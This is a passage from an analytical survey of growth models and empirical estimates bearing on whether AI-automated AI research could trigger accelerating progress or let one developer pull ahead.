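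Today's developers have thousands of researchers and enormous budgets, and they compete with companies of similar size. Their scale makes a sudden takeover by an unknown team less plausible, but it also weakens Hanson's argument from Engelbart, who lacked a large community to supply the many small insights. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI can do expert-level AI research at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such a developer might not need an outside community to supply those insights.

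*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion would be plural and social, with no single giant mind at its centre. The paper may be right about how the agents would work, but one company could own all the agents, and the gains would then be as concentrated as if there were only one mind.

Developers still depend on others for chips, electricity and much else. A developer whose AI did all its software research would meet Yudkowsky's condition for software but not for hardware. Its suppliers could raise their prices or sell to its rivals. Unlike UberTool, developers also sell access to their tools early, although they keep the models themselves private. Selling access brings in money for compute and gives customers some of the benefit, but it also gives rivals something to copy.

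### What would favour each side

Hanson's view would gain support if rivals kept matching each major advance within months, and if most improvement came from many small changes that no company could keep secret. It would also gain support if the leader continued to sell its best models because the income was worth more than a head start.

Yudkowsky's view would gain support if one developer began to produce most of the advances it used, or if its unreleased models moved steadily further ahead of what any rival could build. A leader that stopped selling its best models and used them only for its own research would look much more like UberTool.

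In 2008, Yudkowsky also described two developments that would count against his view. The first, which he thought unlikely, was that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI improving itself. The second, which he thought should not happen at all, was that they would continue just as smoothly to the level of a very smart human and slightly beyond. Frontier models have improved for years through human-led research and growing compute, and they now outperform most experts at some tasks without having set off runaway self-improvement. This is evidence against the sudden explosion he predicted, but a developer's lead could still grow without one if progress sped up and its rival was slow to catch up. If progress became ten times faster, a rival now six months behind would have to cut its delay to about 18 days to stop the gap in efficiency from growing.

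## Growth models of AI improving AI research

How far a leading developer could get ahead depends on how much AI speeds up research. Most recent attempts to calculate this start from an equation for the growth of technology that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is. The two exponents represent two obstacles to research.

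The first exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

The other exponent contains β (beta), which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 24% each time technology doubles. Steady growth therefore requires a growing number of researchers. With the same β and a λ of 0.5, their number has to rise by 74% each time technology doubles. As Ord describes Jones's account, better technology allowed the population to grow, and the larger population kept technology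 growing.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI can do all the work of AI researchers. A becomes the efficiency of the AI, and C is the compute available to run it. If a developer doubles the efficiency, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L equals C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, so progress accelerates even though the developer adds no chips or staff. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows.

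Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles under steady growth when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 74% more researchers to keep growth steady but provides 100% more, so growth accelerates.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which equals 1.1 in the example. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values are not comparable.

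Forethought's report on automating AI research, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, centers on this condition. They use A for software as a whole, including both what AI can do and how efficiently it runs. They count an improvement in ability as one doubling of A if it adds as much to AI's research output as doubling the number of copies would. This puts all software progress on one scale, but someone has to judge how many extra copies a more capable model is worth.

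Some models assume that each doubling of research effort brings a fixed number of doublings in software. One argument for this assumption is that researchers find the easy ideas first, and each idea tends to improve software by some percentage. Another is that many industries show a similar pattern in production. For decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. The evidence from industry is indirect, since much of the saving comes from practice in making things rather than from research.

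### Acceleration can be slow

In the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, this factor is 0.93, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Raising β to 0.7 makes the factor 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The table shows both cases and the borderline between them, assuming the first doubling takes one year.

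| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 1.25 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Length of second doubling (years) | 0.93 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Length of tenth doubling (years) | 0.54 | 1 | 3.5 |
| First ten doublings complete after | 7.5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| All further doublings complete after | 15 years | Never | Never |

The first column meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and on paper its efficiency becomes infinite after about 15 years, but little dramatic happens for a long time. After three years, efficiency is about 9 times its starting level in the first column and about 6 times in the last.

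A loop that fails the condition can also be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both examples leave out stepping on toes, which would make the doubling times change more gradually.

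Knowing r alone therefore isn't enough to forecast the speed of progress. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, r would still be 1.25, but the series in the table would end after less than 8 years instead of 15. The length of the first doubling matters even more, because cutting it from a year to a month makes every later doubling twelve times as fast.

### A simulation of progress after full automation

Davidson and Tom Houlden quantify this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine that a developer replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900 while the number of chips stays fixed. Since experiments need compute as well as labour, they give the two equal weight, which halves the exponent on labour and lowers r.

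Their simulation draws values at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on extra parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because labour has diminishing returns. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times faster, or about 15 times faster in total. Other methods, including small surveys of AI researchers, mostly gave speed-ups of between 10 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of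 the easy improvements.

Software's distance to its limits is the least certain of the four parameters. The estimate starts from a guess that training the first fully automated researcher might take 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, then adds an allowance for ways in which human learning could itself be more efficient. In each run of the model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limit and reaches zero there, so even a run that starts by accelerating must eventually slow down.

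In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace happens in one year or less. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. In about 20% of runs, more than ten years of progress happens in one year or less.

The one-year odds depend heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. With compute fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would achieve this in a year, and about 60% of the speed-ups in their range are larger than that. So the odds would be about the same if the pace of progress jumped once and then stayed constant.

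Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. Without it, fitting three years of progress into four months would require an initial speed-up of at least 18, and only about a fifth of the values in the range are that high. In the simulation, which includes acceleration, this happens in about 40% of runs. Even so, the loop builds up gradually. With r at 2.5, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles.

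Davidson and Houlden also tried allowing for the time needed to retrain each new model, which hardly changed the odds. In another variation, AI sped up research gradually in the years before full automation. The odds of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 20% to about 30%, but this version also started with a higher r and more room for improvement, so gradual automation may not explain the difference. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

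### The time it takes to go round the loop

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can end in a mathematical singularity.

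Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level. If growth is continuous, capability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If growth is added once a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million in the fifth year, but it remains finite after any number of years.

Ord's theorem states that growth in such rounds reaches a singularity only if it meets two conditions, and that it always does if it meets both:

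- The lengths of all the rounds, continued forever, add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

The rounds therefore have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes a year divided by its number, as in the slower variant of Yudkowsky's series, the total is infinite, however much improvement each round adds. The total becomes finite if the year is divided by the round's number raised to the power 1.01.

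Growth can be slow for decades before a singularity. If the rounds shrink at this slightly faster rate, and the gains are 1, then a half, then a third and so on, the process meets both conditions. But the singularity is about 100 years away, and capability rises from 1 to only about 6 in the first five years. In the same five years, the process with yearly rounds passes 3 million, though it never reaches a singularity. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that capability will become literally infinite, but it gives little reason to expect slow growth over the next few years.

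Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model might take seconds, but that alone would soon stop bringing gains. Training a better underlying model takes months, and developing a new way of printing chips can take decades. Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about shortening training. A developer that made training 30 times more efficient could use part of the gain to cut training runs to a third of their length and the rest to train with ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would keep shortening training runs, though presumably not forever.

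If the generation time reaches a minimum, and each round still improves AI by a fixed percentage, Ord expects growth in an explosion to speed up as AI takes over the research, then settle at a high, steady rate, and finally level off near some limit. He thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year. He suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which would give outsiders evidence that a single growth rate cannot provide.

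*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a related limit in a model where improvements take time to affect later research. The model's central quantity is the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is 1.5, extra staff and compute can make small gains grow faster, but the gains never multiply by more than 1.5 per development cycle, or 2.25 per year with six-month cycles. More spending can also speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress does not prove that the loop is sustaining itself.

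### Research that many AI systems cannot share

Under Jones's λ, each additional researcher contributes less than the one before, but always contributes something. If λ is 0.5, a developer with about 2.8 billion times as many researchers could do a year's research in ten minutes. Trammell finds this implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

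AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run arbitrarily short. AI researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model may be particularly bad at producing different ideas because they share biases. But they can start with identical knowledge and exchange code and results without years of training, so Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could greatly raise the number who can work together.

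A one-time rise would not be enough if the number of AI researchers kept growing. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of using it all at once. This gives three cases:

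- **The means of dividing research improve at least as fast as research effort grows.** The standard model still applies, and r determines whether progress accelerates.
- **They improve more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology as a whole.** An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- **They improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth.** AI may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

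The historical value of r is therefore more informative when it is low. A value below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model, as in the standard one, but all three cases remain possible if r is above 1. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to find when extra agents stop helping. Using a short period and the same problem would help separate the limits of parallel work from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

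### The assumptions that matter most

Growth models can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which of them most need testing, but not whether the assumptions are true. Probably the most important assumption is that AI can do all of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption and also objects to treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. If they were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

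Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. AI's capability determines the share of tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency determines how much work it does on them with a given amount of compute. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

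Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated cases when the ranges are based on recent data. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so better measurements of efficiency would be especially useful.

The results also depend on how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. If AI could do unlimited work on 90% of research tasks, but none of it could make up for scarce work on the other 10%, the tenfold limit from Amdahl's law would apply. At the middle value that Tadepalli uses for this substitution, the limit would be about 370-fold. Nobody can infer the right value from a graph of past AI progress, because people still did most of the work during that period. Tadepalli's model also leaves out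 shortages of experimental compute, which could lower both figures.

Another assumption is that the same equation holds from the first doubling to the last. Ord points out that returns can stay strong for years and then fade, or start weak and then strengthen, so measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether an explosion will happen. Still, finding that r is well above 1 and has not been falling should make acceleration seem more likely.

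These models probably underestimate total progress because they assume fixed compute, while developers are still buying chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second loop in which higher economic output pays for more research.

Finally, most of these models have a single A for everyone, so they cannot show who gets ahead. Burtsev extends his model to several developers and confirms an implication of Yudkowsky's k, that an industry can sustain acceleration even if no developer could do so alone. Suppose that there are two similar developers, and that each unit of improvement leads to 0.6 units of further improvement at the developer that made it and 0.5 at the other. Either developer's loop would fade on its own, but across both developers each unit leads to 1.1 more. If one developer kept all its improvements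 secret, it might gain on its rival for a time, but neither would have self-sustaining acceleration any more.

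## Growth models that add reinvested income

With a fixed stock of chips, a developer can speed up AI progress only by improving its software. If it earns more, it can also buy more chips.

A similar loop between population and technology ran through most of human history. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

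That loop has since broken down. People no longer have more children when output rises, so growth doesn't produce more human researchers. But a society can still spend its extra output on machines, which makes labour the scarce input that holds growth back, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They calculate that if AI could do research as efficiently as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of those chips has been doubling about every ten months.

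Spending income on automated research does not guarantee explosive growth. Across the whole economy, ideas get harder to find so quickly that the return to research, r, is only about a third. With that value, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all research, but not production, would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. They expect a burst of faster growth first, while spending on automated research rises sharply. For the growth rate to keep rising, AI would also have to automate other work, or a kind of research in which ideas get harder to find more slowly.

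### The explosion condition with several sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* combines these possibilities in one model. AI can do part of the work in four activities: producing goods and services, software research, hardware research, and general research on all other technology. Better software and better hardware both increase the amount of AI labour that a given sum of money buys, and higher output provides more money. Growth is explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if:

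p + s/β_s + h/β_h + g/(w × β_g) > 1

Here p, s, h and g are the shares of the work that AI does in production, software research, hardware research and general research. Each β is a rate of diminishing returns. It gives the percentage by which research effort must rise, after a 1% improvement in the technology, to keep the technology growing at the same rate. The authors use 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. The last symbol, w, is labour's share of income, about 0.6. With these values the condition becomes:

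p + s + 5h + 0.54g > 1

Hardware research has by far the largest weight because new ideas in that field have only slowly become harder to find. Suppose AI does 20% of hardware research and chips become twice as good. Keeping up the same rate of progress then takes about 15% more research effort. But the better chips also double the amount of AI labour, which raises total research effort by about 15% because AI does 20% of the work. The two effects cancel exactly, so growth accelerates if AI does more than 20% of the research.

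General research has the smallest weight. When general technology doubles, output doubles at first, then rises further as people invest the extra output in machines and buildings. The labour share appears in the condition because of this second effect. Output ends up about 3.2 times as large and can pay for 3.2 times as much AI labour, but keeping general technology growing at the same rate now requires 8.6 times as much research effort.

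The table shows how much automation the condition requires in different cases.

| What AI automates | Share that AI must exceed |
|---|---|
| All four activities equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100%, so full automation is borderline |
| Production only | 100%, so full automation is borderline |
| General research only | Full automation is not enough |

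The low thresholds depend heavily on the return to hardware research. Forethought starts from a similar return, about 5, and then adjusts it. If people's intellectual work is only 60% of the input to hardware research, the return falls to about 3. It then rises to about 6 because a developer can use better chips to train more capable models as well as to run more copies of them. It falls to about 4 as researchers use up the easy ideas. Forethought lowers it further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. If the return fell all the way to 1, the threshold for automating everything equally would rise from 13% to 28%.

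Forethought based its note on then-unpublished mathematical work by two of the model's four authors. Its simpler rule is to add up the returns of all the loops involved and check whether the total is above 1. Forethought guesses that software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration once AI has taken over the research, that software and chip technology together have about a 75% chance, and that adding chip production by robots raises this to about 90%. These guesses leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The loops could also fall short together, since all of them weaken if extra intelligence turns out to help research little.

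### A singularity in six years

The paper that presents the four-activity model also includes a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. The simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other activities. Growth then reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. The six years begin only after AI has taken over software research, which may itself take a long time.

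In this scenario the left side of the condition adds up to 1.33. Software research contributes exactly 1 and hardware research another 0.25, so whether the total exceeds 1 depends mostly on AI doing a small part of chip design. The software figure is very uncertain. Forethought cites 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for the return to software research. At 0.5, the total would be 0.83 and growth would not explode, but raising automation in the other activities from 5% to 8% would push the total back above 1.

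Adding reinvested income makes the possibility of an explosion less dependent on software than the single-loop models suggest. The predicted date of an explosion is much less reliable than the conclusion that one is possible. Ord's objection about the time each round takes is especially strong here, because chip factories take years to build.

### The bottleneck objection

An automated share as low as 13% can be enough only because of an assumption about how tasks combine. In the model's basic version, each doubling of the AI labour on 13% of the work raises output by about 9%, however many doublings came before. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already shown that it allows a singularity without full automation. In one of their examples, AI has automated only half of production and half of research,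 and growth still explodes if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5% when the amounts of machinery and labour stay the same. Charles Jones later pointed out a mistake in the published proof, but Trammell supplied a correct proof.

Aghion and colleagues consider a different case more natural, in which tasks are "weak links" and plentiful work on some cannot fully make up for scarce work on others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 0 if no amount of extra work on one task can replace missing work on another. If it is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 13% of tasks produces a one-time gain in output of at most 32%, whereas the same amount of automation causes explosive growth in the Cobb-Douglas case.

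The objection has some historical support. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much further they can improve. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a researcher's work, where computers invert matrices extremely quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

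*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* replies that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, output quadruples each time the share of tasks that need people halves. If the share halves every 70 years, output grows by about 2% a year, a normal rate for a rich country. If it halves every ten years, output grows by about 15% a year. Both rates are steady, and Aghion and colleagues also derive steady growth when AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth explodes only if each halving takes less time than the one before. This could happen if better AI automates the remaining tasks faster, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

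Tadepalli estimates the corresponding speed for AI research from the rising length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete. When research effort doubles, the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output doubles about 3.45 times. Anything above 1 is fast enough, so the estimate gives some support to the view that automation will outrun the bottlenecks in AI research. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, which includes speeds that are too slow. The estimate provides little information about work outside software and research, such as nursing or building power stations.

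*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason why the slowest tasks might catch up. In its model, machines get better at a task as they accumulate data on it. If tasks are weak links, more machines go to the tasks with the least data, where an improvement is worth most. Those tasks then accumulate data faster, and AI eventually automates everything. This mechanism seems plausible for office work, which leaves digital records, but less so for work where each attempt is slow or dangerous.

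If automation advanced far enough, machines would become scarcer than people. Trammell and Korinek describe a point at which there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, so people still do some of them. An extra machine is then as useful as an extra worker. Because money can buy more machines, the economy would return to the old loop, in which output pays for more of the input that limits it.

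Natural resources could eventually run short too. Trammell and Korinek doubt this will happen soon, since less than 5% of income goes to natural resources and people use less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. They are more cautious about forecasts based on how many of today's tasks AI can do, because people keep inventing new and often more complex tasks.

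The bottleneck argument is therefore better evidence that an explosion would be delayed than that it would never happen. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Chris Tonetti in which AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks still done by people improve slowly and hold growth back. An AI developer could become enormously productive long before the rest of the economy did.

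### The same loop inside one company

The economic loop can also operate within a single company. Cunningham and colleagues note that output in their model can represent either GDP or one AI firm's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop already operates inside AI companies, even though AI has had little measurable effect on GDP.

A company can grow this way for a long time before the size of the economy limits it. For example, a developer with revenue of $10 billion could double it about ten times before reaching a tenth of a $100 trillion world economy. A company can also get more human researchers by paying them to leave other jobs, which the world as a whole cannot do. And it can usually buy chips without affecting their price much. This last advantage disappears if several large developers expand at the same time, because they bid against each other for the same chips.

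Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that adds up the strength of three channels:

- **Research.** Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- **Income spent on making models.** More capable AI brings in income, which pays for training compute and data, which make AI more capable.
- **Income spent on research.** More capable AI brings in income, which pays for experimental and inference compute, which help researchers find better algorithms.

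Acceleration sustains itself if the channels' strengths add up to more than 1. The second channel could in principle sustain acceleration without any new algorithms, if enough money went into chips and data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research channel has a strength of 0.5 and the two income channels have strengths of 0.3 each. No channel is enough alone, but the total is 1.1. If income rose only half as much with each gain in capability, the income channels would have strengths of 0.15 each and the total would fall to 0.8.

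These strengths depend on percentage changes, so the effect of competition depends on how it reduces a developer's income. If competition always takes half of what a developer would otherwise earn, the developer has less to spend and progresses more slowly. But a 10% rise in capability still increases its income by the same percentage as it would without competition, so the condition doesn't change. If competition instead pushes prices down further each time capability rises, income responds less to each improvement, and both income channels weaken.

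The condition assumes that when a developer's income is 1% higher, its additions to compute and data are also 1% larger. A company that pays large dividends as it grows, or can't get electricity for new chips, would add less. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest replacing revenue with the developer's whole budget, including money from investors. The income channels would then depend on how much more money investors are willing to provide when models improve.

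Nobody has yet measured the whole condition for a developer. Including income requires estimates of five more elasticities, which Cunningham and colleagues leave to future work. They estimate that one more unit of capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, but this covers only the research channel. Any contribution from income would lower that threshold.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

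The income channels work only if progress in AI produces something that customers or investors will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help AI research, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. An AI system might become excellent at speeding up training code but remain a poor assistant to a hospital manager.

The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster on research benchmarks while economic output barely changed. Broad capabilities would also accelerate only if gains in algorithmic efficiency kept improving them about as much as before. This might not happen if AI could learn algorithm design from quick automatic tests but needed data that nobody had collected to learn other jobs.

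In a narrow acceleration, the research channel would still work, but the developer would earn little from each improvement and so have less to reinvest. In the invented example above, the total would fall from 1.1 to 0.5 if the improvements did not raise income at all. The developer could continue for a while on its savings or on money from hopeful investors. Once that money ran out, it would have to manage with the chips it already had.

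Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that real capabilities do not divide neatly into narrow and broad. Narrow progress would probably extend to many tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. Businesses will pay for programming, so a developer could earn a lot from skills that also help its research. A narrow system might also discover a method that lets AI learn new jobs from very little data, and so turn narrow progress into broad progress.

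AI's abilities may be too narrow to keep the research channel going. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use by 90% reduces the total from 100 units to 55, but even eliminating it would reduce the total only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows until AI learns to improve the other process.

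### Progress fast enough to destroy profits

Rapid progress can also make each new AI model less profitable. In a growth model by Aghion and colleagues, every innovation displaces the one before it and still requires some human research. As AI shortens the time between innovations, each one earns money for a shorter period. In the extreme case, the reward for human research falls to zero and growth tapers off.

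A developer could face the same problem. Suppose it spends $5 billion on a model that brings in a profit of $1 billion a month until a rival releases a better one. If that takes a year, the developer makes $7 billion more than it spent. If it takes three months, the developer loses $2 billion, even though better models are coming out four times as often. It might then keep its methods secret to delay rivals, as Aghion and colleagues expect innovators to do when AI makes imitation easier.

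## Estimates from past research and compute data

Researchers usually estimate the return to research, r, by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every eight months and effort doubles every year, efficiency doubles one and a half times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.5.

This method assumes that both have been growing at steady rates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that it can also mislead when extra researchers barely speed up efficiency improvements. The ratio then mostly reflects how fast the field was hiring.

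Fitting the whole Jones equation to the data avoids this problem but requires much better records. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. It is also hard to decide whose effort to count. For a chess program, researchers could count only the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. The small group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower r.

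### Estimates from before 2025

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues applied the method to several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured effort as research spending divided by researchers' wages. In their chip data, which Thorstad also used, 21 doublings of capacity took just over four doublings of effort, so r was about 5, compared with about a third for the economy as a whole.

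Bloom's team could study only cases where it could match research to results. Erdil and colleagues quote the team as saying it left out the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and the team did not know how to add up the research behind them.

Erdil and colleagues studied software, and one of their main examples was Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its efficiency by how much less computation it needed to play equally well. Efficiency improved gradually between 2013 and 2024, apart from a jump in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. They estimated r at 0.83, and Tadepalli calculates a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from the reported error.

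Forethought's report on automating AI research lists further estimates by the research group Epoch AI, where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked. The central values are 1.1 for linear programming (a method of allocating limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

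None of these figures concerns language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides half of what an estimate for them would need, the growth rate of efficiency. It compares 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the yearly gain could be between 1.8-fold and more than sixfold.

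In March 2025, Forethought used this evidence to guess that r was between 1 and 4. It raised the measured values because they left out two kinds of progress. Improvements made after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities might raise it by up to another factor of two. Both adjustments are judgements, since nobody has measured either effect on r.

### Newer estimates

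Later estimates of efficiency growth disagree even more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold a year for the whole training process and a 2026 estimate of tenfold. Tadepalli relies mainly on the efficiency of running finished models, because it determines how many AI researchers a developer can run. The inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find slower progress, very little of which is independent of the size of the training run.

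Estimates of research effort differ too. Tadepalli uses the number of staff at frontier developers, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental compute and use a growth rate of threefold a year. The table shows the r that each combination implies.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Yearly gain | r if effort grows 2.4-fold | r if effort grows threefold |
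|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Whole training process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Running finished models, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Initial training at the largest scale, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Only gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.1-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |

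Some of these combinations divide progress in one period by hiring in another. Tadepalli acknowledges this weakness in the figures for running models. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. When the cases are ranked by efficiency growth, acceleration sustains itself in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

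Tadepalli also cites 2025 estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which are 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for image recognition. These estimates measure research effort by counting published papers, a method that misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Modern language models, for instance, depend on a type of shortcut between network layers that researchers developed for image recognition. A broader count would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI developers.

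### Gains that appear only at large scale

To find out where past progress came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular innovations, then measured how much more compute the versions without them needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. All the innovations together made a 7.9-fold difference, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains. The earlier estimates implied a total of about 22,000-fold.

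Most of that gap closes if some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. The clearest case is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which began to replace an older design called the LSTM in 2017. The transformer's compute savings over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and colleagues raised the performance that both designs had to reach. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and quantity of data multiplies the savings by 3.7, and everything else in their reconstruction multiplies them by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes whose savings depend on the size of the training run account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

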